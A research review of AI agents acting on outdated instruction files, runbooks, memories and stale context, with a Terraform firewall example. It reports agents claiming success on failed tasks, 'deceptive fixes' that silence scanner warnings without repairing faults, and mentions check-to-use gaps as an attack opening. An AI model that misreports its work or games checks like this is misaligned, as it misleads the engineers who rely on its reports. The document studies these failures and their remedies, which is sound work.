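| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| File location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Whether agents followed the outdated instructions depended on the task. Every repair in pyflow ended with running the tests, so the agent always had a use for the test command. In aghub, the agent went to the outdated folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, but in only 16 of 40 when the report named the faulty function. No task in cog required the misplaced file. Agents used an old path in 133 runs but cited the instruction file as the source beforehand in only two.

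When agents ran the outdated test command, it failed but appeared to succeed. Agents often shorten long output by passing it to a second program, such as "tail", which prints only the last lines. The shell, which runs the commands, then reports only whether "tail" succeeded. The test program found no folder, ran no tests and exited with an error, but the agent received a success signal. This happened at least once in 64 of the 80 runs, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error. The printed text usually showed that no tests had run, although Haiku discarded error messages in 16 of its 38 runs with the old command. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repaired code ran no tests.

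Even so, the agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated line and 240 of 244 with the corrected one. The researchers detected extra effort only for Sonnet on the test command, where it made about two more tool calls per run (7.8 against 5.8), and they call that estimate exploratory.

After using an old path, the agents found the current one in 130 of 133 runs, typically within a couple of calls. Only 21 of their final replies mentioned the mismatch, and none recommended a correction. Nobody had asked the agents to edit the instruction files, and none did in any of the 732 runs, so the next session will start with the same outdated path.

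Deleting the line worked less well than correcting it. In aghub, agents still guessed the old folder from the structure of the code, and in pyflow, Sonnet needed as many calls without a test command as with the wrong one. Mohammadi and colleagues saw similar guessing when they withheld every fact a task required. GPT-5, in Codex CLI, carried on without them in all eight runs, while Claude Opus, in Claude Code, reported in all eight that it was blocked.

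### Why a wrong path does less harm than a wrong convention

Agents followed outdated lines in both studies, and the harm depended on whether the outdated line caused an error. When a document gives a folder's old location, the command fails and the agent starts searching. But when a document gives the wrong convention, such as using print() in a project that uses logging, the code still runs and nothing prompts the agent to reconsider.

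An automated test of whether a program runs will usually miss a wrong convention, so a reviewer has to notice it. In Xu and Wu's ordinary set-up, all 80 of Claude Code's runs passed their tests, although most of its choices departed from the project's conventions. The only test failures came from Codex CLI's rewrites.

An AI tool's mistake can also go unnoticed when the outdated document describes a system that still works. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes building a multiplayer game with Claude Code over 283 sessions. One specification still referred to old data fields for combat after the game had moved to a new system, so the agent connected the damage calculations to the deprecated code. The result looked correct, and the error was found only in testing. This is one developer's report, but it shows why it matters whether engineers remove the old version.

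### Should an agent follow the live system instead?

Xu and Wu's sentence amounts to a general remedy, which is to trust the code when it disagrees with the document. This works well for lines that describe the system. For example, "We use print for progress messages" is false if every module uses logging.

Other lines state rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit." That rule does not become outdated because someone skipped the tests last week. If the system contradicts a rule, the system may be wrong. Xu and Wu make this distinction and suggest that developers train models to check descriptions against the code while still following rules.

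Xu and Wu's experiment could not show what happens when the file's rule is right, because the file was deliberately outdated in every project. Mohammadi and colleagues did run trials in which the standard was right and the code was wrong, and there the agents produced better results by following the document. If those agents had been given Xu and Wu's sentence, they would presumably have copied the bad code, but no one has tested that combination.

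An agent can't tell from wording alone whether a line describes the code or sets a rule for it. "Store amounts of money as whole cents" could be an old description of code that has since changed, or a new rule that a team adopted last month and has so far applied to half of its modules. In both cases, the agent finds code that contradicts the file.

| Line | What kind of line it is | What the live system can settle |
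|---|---|---|
| "The tests are in tests/ifds" | Description | Whether the folder exists |
| "Use print() for progress messages" | Usually a description worded as a command | Which convention the code uses now |
| "Only the payments servers may reach the database" | Rule | Whether anyone is breaking it |
| "Attach the role ops-admin to the payments job" | Instruction that assumes the role has limited rights | Which rights the role has today, but not which ones the job should have |

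Following the live system can be dangerous when it comes to access rules. Suppose an engineer opened the payments database to the whole internal network during an emergency and never closed it. An agent that treats the firewall's current settings as correct would copy the mistake to the next server, and might report the written rule as outdated.

A narrower version of the remedy avoids this. The agent treats the live system as the authority on what exists and the rule as the authority on what should exist, and it refers any conflict between them to a person. The half of Xu and Wu's sentence about reporting conflicts fits this version, and it worked in every run. But the agents reported conflicts in their final replies, after they had written the code. An agent changing a live firewall would have to report the conflict before making the change.

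### What carries over from code to operations

All three experiments used coding tasks. Xu and Wu constructed the conflicts they tested, as did Mohammadi and colleagues. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested two models from one company on mostly small bugs. The percentages from these experiments don't estimate how often an operations agent will follow an outdated runbook.

The results apply most directly to infrastructure as code, because an agent edits infrastructure files in a repository and may load an instruction file in the same way. If the agent rewrote existing files to match an outdated line in the instructions, as Codex CLI did in a quarter of its ordinary runs, the next deployment could change running systems. The original tests in Xu and Wu's projects exposed most of those rewrites, but a repository of Terraform files may have no comparable tests.

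Runbooks and wikis are a less certain case, because their text can reach the model in different ways. Some software inserts the retrieved passages into the prompt beside the user's question. In other products the agent calls a search tool, and the runbook arrives as tool output, which would rank equally with a reading from the live system. The agent might still follow the written guidance, as happened with STYLE.md, particularly if the company has told it to consult the runbooks first, as D'Antonio and Xie told theirs.

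Another, more basic difference is that a coding agent usually has to open the existing code to extend it, so it sees the contradiction. An operations agent learns a role's current rights only if it queries them, which requires both permission and a reason to look. Claude Code reported the conflicts it saw, but an operations agent that never queries the role won't see a conflict to report.

No experiment here covers the kind of change in the payments example, where a name stays the same but its meaning changes. The agents that went to a missing folder recovered because the attempt failed. Attaching "ops-admin" to the payments job would produce no error, because the role exists and the command works as the runbook describes.

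## Do an agent's own notes and experience become outdated in the same way?

Yes. In experiments, agents that had completed a task once rarely checked whether their method still worked. If an agent attaches "ops-admin" to the payments job and gets no error, it may save the procedure as successful. The outdated fact is then in the agent's own notes as well as the runbook, and the agent may not open the runbook next time.

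### What an agent records about its own work

An agent's most basic record is the conversation, the running text of requests, tool calls and results that the model receives again at every step. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this text as append-only, meaning that the software adds to the end and leaves earlier entries unchanged. If an agent reads that a setting is 100 and somebody then changes it, the 100 stays in the text, and the model keeps using it until the agent reads the setting again or the software reports the change.

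Claude Code keeps notes for itself between sessions, about things such as build commands and debugging. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that these notes stay on the machine where the agent wrote them. Two engineers on one project can therefore have agents with different notes, and correcting the shared CLAUDE.md doesn't change either set.

AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, keeps a file for each alarm listing its past causes. It also stores standing directives from users. One example in AWS's *DevOps Agent Memories* is "Lambdas are no longer used. The service uses Fargate." Lambda and Fargate are two ways of running programs on AWS. The directive corrects an outdated belief, but it will become outdated too if the team moves the service off Fargate.

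Agents also save skills, which are reusable procedures or scripts. According to AWS's *Learned Skills*, the same agent writes one skill that maps the company's resources, including table names and queue addresses, and updates it when someone adds, changes or removes an integration. Renaming a table is not a change to an integration, so the map could keep the old name until someone regenerates it. A second skill holds query templates that worked in past investigations. The agent rewrites this skill every 30 investigations and, if it has live access, leaves out patterns that no longer hold.

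There is little public evidence of harm from such records. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* mentions, in one sentence, an agent that repeated outdated deployment advice because its memory still contained a superseded runbook. The experiments are reported in much more detail.

### Outdated experience can be worse than none

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool changes after an agent has used it successfully. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In some cases a field had a new name, and in others a number kept its range but changed its meaning, so that priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. The tools gave the same reply to correct and outdated requests and ignored any field they did not recognise, so the replies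 did not show that anything had changed.

An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then received another of the same kind. The second task ran either on the same version, which made the agent's experience valid, or on the other version, which made it outdated. Other agents did only the second task. All the agents could search the current documentation and look up what the service had stored. The experiment used six models and more than 12,000 trials.

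In one trial, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled an event and put the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests", and the tool definition supplied with the next request listed the new name, but the model still wrote "attendees". The service accepted the call but stored an event without participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the event. Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and succeeded.

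| Documentation and type of change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete: new field or value, also shown in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete: new field or value, shown only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete: a number's meaning changed | 88% | 100% | 42% |

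When the documentation was incomplete, agents needed experience because only the earlier request showed what the month numbers meant. Agents without experience had to guess, and they guessed correctly in every run when January was month 1 but in only 40 per cent of runs when January was month 0. Agents with outdated experience did worse than agents that guessed, because they used the old meaning in every first attempt.

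The failures were hard to detect from the agents' own reports. With complete documentation, agents using outdated experience reported that the task was done in 347 of their 348 failed runs. With incomplete documentation, they did so in 92 per cent of failed runs.

### Why the agents did not notice

Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run where it was the only place that listed the fields. Among agents with experience, whether or not that experience was still valid, at most 6 per cent searched before their first change. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noted that the tool definition no longer listed a field but still included it: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

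Agents' success with outdated experience fell as the number of earlier tasks rose, from 46 per cent after one task to 33 per cent after three and 26 per cent after ten. Xu and colleagues have not established the cause. Xu and Wu explain that agents follow outdated instruction files because user instructions outrank tool output, but that explanation does not fit here because an agent's earlier call is not an instruction from anyone.

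The outcome depended mostly on whether the agent checked what the service had stored. In the trials where the tool definition listed the current fields or values, 97 runs used the old form and then read back the stored result, and 94 of them ended correctly. Of the 184 runs that used the old form and did not read back the result, only one ended correctly. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every change and always succeeded, while MiniMax-M3 never did and succeeded in 5 per cent of runs.

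Moving outdated experience out of the conversation reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In tasks that required information from the earlier task, it lowered success by 53 percentage points when it was in the conversation, 30 when it was in a skill, 27 when it was in a memory file and 20 when it was in notes found by search. Between 60 and 73 per cent of the memory files recorded the old field or value.

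### What the remedies cost

Xu and colleagues then tried several ways to help agents whose experience was outdated. For comparison, agents with valid experience needed about three model calls per task. Where the table gives two call counts, the second is for incomplete documentation.

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
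| None | 46% | 23% | 4.0; 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of the update | 50% | Not tested | 3.9 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | Not tested | 4.0 |
| Same instruction in the user's request | 99% | 25% | 3.7; 5.1 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5; 10.6 |
| Service returns the stored object after each change | 79% | Not tested | 4.6 |

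Announcing the update barely helped, even though the notice referred agents to the documentation. The instruction in the system prompt made things worse. Agents followed it in 98 per cent of the earlier tasks but only 4 per cent of the later ones, perhaps because they had already read the documentation and treated the matter as settled.

The same instruction, placed in the user's request, worked almost perfectly when the documentation contained the answer and hardly at all when it did not. Even when the agent's experience was still valid, the instruction increased the text the model had to process by 40 per cent.

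Reading back the result was the only remedy that helped substantially with both kinds of documentation, but it took more than twice as many model calls as a task with valid experience. The agents also still made the wrong change before correcting it. That is harmless in a calendar, but in operations, an agent that deletes the wrong database cannot rely on being able to restore it.

A simple read-back would not catch the error in the payments example either, because the agent would see "ops-admin" attached to the job, as it intended.

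The agents also copied good habits. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves, agents using outdated experience succeeded 88 per cent of the time if that task included a read-back step and 58 per cent if it did not. A saved procedure that includes a check may therefore work better once it is outdated than one that records only the command.

These were small artificial services with one silent change at a time. Half of the models were "Flash" versions, a label vendors use for faster and cheaper models. A real service might alert the agent by rejecting an unknown field, but many do not. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which four of five production endpoints ignored parameters they did not recognise.

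### Recognising that a memory no longer holds

In *Experience Rot* the current facts were available and agents mostly did not look. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, studied a harder case, in which the new information is already in the agent's history but nobody has said that it cancels the old. A user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios about everyday life and asked three kinds of question:

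- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day;
- a neutral request, such as a commuting plan for this week.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 per cent right overall. When the old and new statements concerned the same fact, it correctly answered 92 per cent of direct questions, 71 per cent of neutral requests and 30 per cent of requests that assumed the old fact. When the new statement undermined the old one indirectly, as the broken leg does, the figures were 69, 55 and 14 per cent.

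Both difficulties occur in operations. An engineer who asks an agent to attach "ops-admin" to the payments job "as usual" assumes the old fact still holds. The contractors' arrival undermines the old port rule only indirectly. An agent might have a note that they joined the network, but nobody wrote that this made it unsafe to open the database port to that network.

Better search does not solve this. LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the newer statement for 77.5 per cent of direct questions, but the answer was wrong in 56 per cent of those cases. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that selects which old entries to retire whenever new information arrives. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, but still failed on more than half of neutral requests.

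Agents may also check the wrong memories. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six inherited one-line memories, each linked to its source, and let them open two sources before making a business decision. One memory prohibited a discount, but a later record had withdrawn the prohibition. In the main run, agents opened that memory's source in about a fifth of cases, and 116 of 150 decisions followed the withdrawn rule. When the experimenter replaced one of the agent's two choices with that source, 145 of 150 decisions followed the current record.

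The memory's wording seems to have discouraged agents from checking the source. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition, agents opened the source in two-thirds of cases. Showing the date of the newest record beside each memory made little difference. A one-sentence instruction to prioritize memories that state a limit corrected most of the decisions.

These agents accepted the correction far more readily than the coding agents that followed their instruction files despite seeing code that contradicted them. One likely reason is that the archive contained an explicit statement of which record was current, which live code lacks.

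### When the fact changes between checking and acting

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of it in language-model agents, and treats it mainly as an opening for attackers who swap a file after the agent has checked it. A colleague or another agent can cause the same problem by changing the file in good faith.

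Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give an example from an online shop. An agent reads a configuration file in which orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. Asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that it does not qualify, because the 100 is still in the conversation. They define the condition as follows:

$$\text{stale}(o_i,j)\iff o_i\in C^{j}\ \text{and}\ o_i\neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

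Here $o_i$ is what the agent saw when it read the resource $R$ at step $i$, and $C^j$ is the text the model receives at step $j$. The observation is stale at step $j$ if $C^j$ still contains it but reading $R$ again would give a different result.

The researchers tested three models on 40 questions, changing the relevant file just after the agent had read it. Without a warning, the models answered 15 to 24 questions correctly. An alert that the file had changed raised this to 23 to 31, and making the agent view the exact differences raised it to 31 to 38. In the runs of one model that the researchers examined closely, the alert rarely helped unless the agent reopened the file. When the agent did reopen it, 17 of 18 answers were correct.

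Their own software, Concord, either replaces the old text in the conversation or removes it and makes the agent reread the file. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. But Concord does not revise a plan or summary the agent has already based on the old text. If the agent has written down the conclusion "this order pays for shipping", correcting the 100 does not change that conclusion.

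Lyu and colleagues recorded a similar failure on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that run packaged programs called images. A faulty release had put a bad image on three services. Agent A listed the affected services so it could repair them. Before it did, agent B read the current image of one service and used it to create a small trial copy of that service. About two seconds later, agent A repaired the three services on its list, which did not include the copy. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the bad image and was ready to receive customers' traffic at the next release.

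The system has to check at the moment of the change to close the gap. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with 16 infrastructure operations, including granting and revoking roles, on a PostgreSQL database. They had another program alter the data just before the agent's change took effect. With a separate check beforehand, 45.5 per cent of the changes were unsafe, the same as with no check. Five of the eleven test conditions involved a harmful alteration, which is also 45.5 per cent, so the separate check apparently caught none of them. Checks built into the change itself let no unsafe change through in these conditions.

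A check's usefulness also depends on what it compares. One type blocked a change if the record's version number was different from when the agent read it, which stopped 80 per cent of the changes that would have been safe. Another tested the conditions that made the change safe, such as whether an approval was still valid, and blocked no safe changes. But it covered only conditions that someone had written down, and it missed all five additional hazards outside its list.

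The software also has to supply the version number. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the model supplied, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe changes, mostly because some models miscopied it. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for coding agents, in which the system rejects an edit and returns the current text if the file has changed since the agent read it.

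A version check would not help with the payments job, because "ops-admin" gained its administrator rights months before the agent began work and nothing changes during the session. A check that the role has no administrator rights would prevent the mistake, but only if somebody had thought to require it.

### Correcting the wiki does not correct the agent's copies

Suppose an engineer finally corrects the payments runbook. An agent that used the old version may still have its instructions in several places, and each has its own way of being updated:

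| Copy of the old instruction | What removes or corrects it |
|---|---|
| Search index | Processing the page again |
| Conversation in progress | Reading the page again, or software such as Concord |
| Claude Code's notes | Editing or deleting them on each machine |
| AWS DevOps Agent's notes on alarms | New investigations, or deletion after two weeks without an update |
| AWS DevOps Agent's directives | A user's request to change or delete them |

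Companies can also deliberately copy their wiki into an agent's memory. According to its *Document history*, AWS documented a way in November 2026 to sync pages from Confluence, a widely used wiki product, into one of the agent's memory stores. A correction in Confluence then reaches the agent only after the next sync.

Automatic deletion removes notes that nobody uses, but a note in regular use is more likely to cause harm. If the same alarm keeps firing, each investigation may update the alarm's file and so postpone its deletion. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, deletes stored facts after 28 days without use. It also saves each fact about a repository with a reference to the code that supports it, and checks the fact against that code before using it. GitHub (2026) chose this method partly because a convention that an agent sees in one branch may later change or never be merged.

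That check works when the evidence is in the code. A note that the payments database accepts connections from 10.0.0.0/8 could cite a line in a Terraform file. The line would still be there, but the file would not show that the rule became unsafe when the contractors arrived.

Anyone who corrects the runbook must therefore also find out what agents have saved from it. In AWS's product, an engineer can type "Delete the memory about the old database connection string", but must first know that the memory exists.

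## How does outdated guidance become an insecure or broken configuration?

Following an outdated instruction can produce an insecure configuration without any error message if everything the instruction refers to still exists. The firewall instruction in the payments runbook would do this.

### The firewall rule

An engineer asks an agent to repair the payments job, which cannot connect to its database. The agent finds the runbook, reads the instruction to open port 5432 to 10.0.0.0/8, and adds a rule to the company's Terraform files. On AWS, the rule might look like this:

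```
resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "payments_db" {
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.payments_db.id
  description       = "PostgreSQL from the internal network"
  ip_protocol       = "tcp"
  from_port         = 5432
  to_port           = 5432
  cidr_ipv4         = "10.0.0.0/8"
}
```

A security group is a firewall that AWS places around a machine or database, and an ingress rule lets in one kind of traffic. The "cidr_ipv4" line sets which addresses may connect. An address has 32 bits and "/8" fixes the first eight, so the range contains $2^{32-8}$ = 16,777,216 addresses. Most of them are probably unused, but the rule admits any machine that has one, including the contractors' laptops.

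The rule passes every routine step:

1. **Validation.** The command "terraform validate" checks that the arguments exist and have the right type, and they do.
2. **Planning.** The command "terraform plan" ends with the summary "1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", which looks like any other small change.
3. **Applying.** After "terraform apply", the payments job connects to its database, so the engineer sees that the repair worked.

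None of these steps uses any information about who is on the network. A security scanner that looks for ports open to the whole internet would find nothing either, because 10.0.0.0/8 is a private range.

The contractors cannot read payment records yet because they still need a database password. But they can now try passwords, or exploit a flaw in the database software, from a network that used to contain only employees.

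A corrected runbook would tell the agent to admit only the payments job. The agent would then replace the "cidr_ipv4" line with this one:

```
  referenced_security_group_id = aws_security_group.payments_job.id
```

The plan's summary would be the same for the safe rule and the unsafe one, so a reviewer who read only the summary could not tell them apart.

The same thing can happen without AI. If an engineer had written the wide rule years ago, it would have become unsafe on the day the contractors joined. The agent, however, creates the rule after the reason for it has gone.

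### Which failures are visible

Old guidance can go wrong in four main ways, depending on what has changed since someone wrote it. The database module in the table is a made-up example.

| What changed | Old instruction | Result of following it | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something no longer exists | Use a setting that the vendor has removed | Terraform rejects the file | Usually |
| A name or address now belongs to something else | Check node 1 at 172.17.0.6 | The command succeeds on the wrong machine | Rarely |
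| A default is different | Create the database with the company's standard module, which used to switch on deletion protection | The database works but lacks the protection | Only if the new default is stricter |
| A security assumption no longer holds | Open port 5432 to 10.0.0.0/8 | The job works and contractors can reach the database | No |

**The guidance refers to something that no longer exists.** When Terraform rejects an argument, the error message gives the argument's name, file and line, so an agent can often correct the mistake at once. But a missing item can produce a misleading sign of success, as it did when Mehtiyev and colleagues had agents run a test command for a folder that had moved. Vendors also often deprecate a feature before removing it, meaning that it still works but they advise against using it. Terraform accepts a deprecated setting until a later major release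 removes it, so an old instruction can succeed for years and then suddenly fail.

**A name or address now belongs to something else.** After engineers rename a server, a command that uses the old name fails visibly if the name is unused, but reaches the wrong server if they have reused it. Abuzakuk and colleagues describe a tool that keeps a list of machines and their addresses and pings a machine to see whether it responds. After a network event, the router gives node 1's address to an unrelated device. The device answers the ping, and the agent concludes that node 1 is healthy.

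**A default is different.** Runbooks leave out settings that were right by default when the author wrote them. A stricter new default tends to break something, such as a connection, which leads somebody to investigate. A looser one breaks nothing, so in the invented module nobody would notice the missing deletion protection until someone deleted the database.

**A security assumption no longer holds.** Every name, address and setting in the runbook can be current, but the instruction relied on an unwritten assumption that everyone on the network was an employee. Terraform has no field for that assumption, so it cannot check it.

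### What models get wrong without an outdated document

An agent with an up-to-date runbook would still make some mistakes. Several studies measure how often models write faulty infrastructure code, but none gives the model an outdated internal document, so they measure model error in general.

In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write Terraform files for 458 tasks without giving it any documentation. Terraform rejected 288 of the files. Another 46 were valid but did not do what the task required, and 124 succeeded.

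The rejected files contained 774 errors, most of them names or settings that did not fit Terraform's definitions. The researchers searched the 2017 to 2025 change history of the AWS provider, the plug-in Terraform uses to control AWS, to find out whether the unrecognised names were old or invented.

| Unrecognised name | Invented | Deprecated |
|---|---|---|
| Argument (a single setting) | 309 | 17 |
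| Block (a group of settings) | 102 | 2 |
| Resource type | 44 | 0 |

Only 19 of these 474 errors, or 4 per cent, came from deprecated elements. The true share may be a little higher, because the search counted a name as deprecated only if its entry in the change history contained the word "deprecated". If the entry described a removal in other words, the name would have counted as invented.

Outdated knowledge accounted for a larger share of the errors in files that Terraform accepted than in those it rejected. Of the 42 errors the researchers classified in the accepted files, 10 (24 per cent) were uses of an outdated or deprecated resource. Ten cases are few, but the pattern is what one would expect if deprecated elements keep working for a while, because Terraform would then accept files that use them.

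That knowledge came from GPT-4o's training, not from a company's wiki. But when Nekrasov and colleagues supplied passages from current Terraform documentation, overall success rose from 27.1 to as much as 62.6 per cent. They did not test an old edition of the documentation, so their results don't show how much harm outdated passages do.

#### Valid files that are not secure

A file that Terraform accepts may still be insecure. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz had seven models write 3,570 files for storage, encryption keys and networks on AWS. They checked the valid files with two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, which compare configuration files with lists of security rules. WizardCoder-33B, an open model, produced valid files 77.8 per cent of the time, but none of those in the security comparison passed Checkov.

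The prompts came in three versions, with either no security instructions, general guidelines, or a detailed list of the settings that the scanners require. With no instructions, Claude Opus 4's output passed Trivy in 4 of 134 cases and Checkov in none. With the detailed list, its output passed Trivy in 124 (92.5 per cent) and Checkov in 31 (23.1 per cent). More detail did not always help, since GPT-5.4's output passed Trivy 51 times with the general guidelines but only 24 times with the list.

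A failed Checkov scan does not necessarily mean that a system is in danger. The two rules that the files broke most often require event notifications for storage and a copy of the data in a second region, which many systems can do without. For outdated guidance, it matters more that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added protections mostly when the text they were given asked for them. If the same is true of runbooks, an agent cannot be relied on to add a restriction that an old runbook omits.

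Vargas and colleagues also found outdated syntax. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, put version settings inside the definition of a storage bucket, which newer versions of the AWS provider no longer accept. Terraform rejected those files, so the mistake was visible.

#### Comparison with human engineers

Counts of insecure files do not show whether models are worse than the people they assist. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) added a human baseline. It used three scanners to check 1,196 files that twelve model set-ups wrote for 100 scenarios, and 634 published templates written by people. Shaw calculated the findings per resource in each file, and compared only files of similar size because small files have more findings per resource.

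Every set-up had 3.21 to 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human templates. The ratio was highest, at 4.9, for files with a single resource. For files with twenty or more resources it was 1.4, and that difference from the human templates could be due to chance. Shaw points out that reviewers are least likely to look closely at very short files, and the firewall rule for the payments database is one resource in eight lines.

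This result is somewhat weaker because in 52 of the 100 scenarios, the prompt included a request for something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote login. Without those scenarios, the models still had about 2.4 to 3.9 times as many findings as people. The human templates came from public collections that include reference examples, so they may be tidier than what engineers write during an outage.

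Prompts that ask for an insecure setting resemble an outdated runbook in that both put the unsafe value in the model's input. But the models in the study had no live system to check and no newer information that contradicted the request, so the study cannot show whether a model would notice that an instruction was out of date.

Networking was the largest named category, with 4,554 findings, followed by identity and access management with 2,849. That ranking is uncertain because 27,111 of the 38,803 findings did not fit any named category.

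### Repairs that silence a warning

An agent asked to repair a fault can also remove the warning without fixing the fault. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) call this a deceptive fix in *TerraProbe*. They gave three models a Terraform file and one Checkov warning, and asked for the smallest change that would resolve the warning. Each model produced 96 repairs, 28 for faults they had planted and 68 for real files from public repositories.

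For their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the results depended on how much they checked:

- 83.3 per cent of the repairs removed the warning;
- 39.6 per cent produced a working Terraform plan;
- 10.4 per cent left a file with no Checkov warnings at all.

The researchers then manually assessed the repairs whose plans they could compare with the original. All 23 repairs of planted faults were genuine, but 10 of the 14 repairs to real files were deceptive. The other two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 9 and 8 deceptive repairs out of 14.

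The share of about two-thirds is much less reliable than it looks. Most of the real files could not produce a plan in the test environment because other files they needed were missing. When the researchers supplied substitutes, they could judge 31 repairs by the main model, and none was deceptive. If those 31 add to the original 14, as the totals suggest, the share falls to 10 of 45, or 22 per cent.

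Nine of the main model's ten deceptive fixes also concern a single Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11. Alsaid and colleagues describe it as a ban on permissions that cover every resource, but Vargas and colleagues list it as a requirement to log network traffic. If the rule is about logging, the permission that remained after the repair did not cause the warning, and someone needs to reassess those nine cases.

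Newer models also make repairs that miss the fault. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick on 70 faulty files. A repair counted as successful if the file was readable, the original warning was gone and no new warning had appeared. Every repair was readable, but only 32 to 50 per cent succeeded on a single attempt. In one case the fault was an unencrypted disk, but Sonnet 4.6 switched off the server's public address instead. That change looks like a security improvement, so a reviewer could easily approve it.

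When Chauhan returned the results from the scanner, Checkov, to the model and allowed two more attempts, 68 to 92 per cent of repairs succeeded. One of the two single-attempt prompts did not tell the model which fault to repair, which may explain part of the original failure rate. Chauhan also used Checkov to judge the repairs made with its feedback, so a repair that merely hid the fault from the scanner would have counted as a success.

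### The closest test of outdated material

One experiment deliberately gave models old material, though it used Python code rather than infrastructure files or a company's documents (*When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, 2026). Weng, Yang and colleagues found 17 functions whose arguments had changed, in five open-source projects. They asked two models to write code that calls each function, and varied which version of the function the models saw.

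| Material in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: obsolete calls | GPT-4.1-mini: obsolete calls |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old version only | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Neither | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Without either version of the snippet, the models seldom wrote a correct call, but they did not write the obsolete one. The old snippet therefore caused the obsolete calls, in addition to lacking useful information. Supplying both versions removed most of the obsolete calls, and their order made no overall difference.

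Weng and colleagues call the result an upper bound, because the prompt instructed the models to use the retrieved code and did not include its age. Both models are also small by current standards. An obsolete call like this often stops the program with an error, whereas the payments rule would not. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on infrastructure, with the same agent writing a firewall rule from an outdated runbook and from a corrected one.

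### Configuration drift

Terraform files can also become outdated, causing configuration drift. Unlike wiki pages, these files directly control what Terraform changes, so an old value can return to the live system without a model misreading anything.

Suppose a security engineer notices the open database port and narrows the rule in the AWS console. The Terraform file still contains 10.0.0.0/8, so the next Terraform plan will include a change back to the wide range. If somebody approves that plan, the contractors can reach the database again.

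Engineers have good reasons to bypass infrastructure-as-code files. In *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) found through interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers do this to fix outages quickly, try out performance settings, and turn on extra logging while debugging. Terraform can detect changed settings on resources it manages, but it does not discover resources created outside it.

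#### Agents that update the files

Yang and colleagues built NSync, a system that brings Terraform files up to date. It reads the cloud provider's audit log, which records changes made through Terraform, a web console or a script. A language model labels each recorded action, for example as the creation or deletion of a resource, and software discards changes that later ones cancelled out. An agent then edits the Terraform files to match the remaining changes. It can call a tool that lists only the resources that still differ, and it saves notes on successful repairs for later use.

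The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, the largest with 1,930 resources. NSync corrected the files on the first attempt in 80 per cent of cases, and an ordinary agent using the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 49 per cent. With three attempts, NSync succeeded in 97 per cent of cases and the ordinary agent in 71 per cent.

The ordinary agent relied on "terraform plan", which treats the outdated file as correct and lists the steps needed to undo the live change. The outdated file sometimes misled the agent into concluding that applying it would solve the problem, although Yang and colleagues do not report how often. The form of the information also affected results. On one project, NSync's success within three attempts fell from 98 to 60 per cent without the tool that lists the remaining differences.

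NSync treats every manual change as one that should stay, and the paper leaves distinguishing good changes from bad ones to future work. NSync would correctly preserve an engineer's narrowing of the database rule, but if an engineer had opened the port during an outage and forgotten to close it, NSync would also write that opening into the files as the intended state. The audit log records the change but may not show whether it was meant to last.

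#### When the tools are wrong

Agents that look for drift also depend on tools that read the live system, and those tools can return wrong information, as in the node 1 example. Abuzakuk and colleagues designed RIVA to handle such errors. One agent decides which property to check, a second runs the checks, and the first may reach a conclusion only after two different tools have examined the same property.

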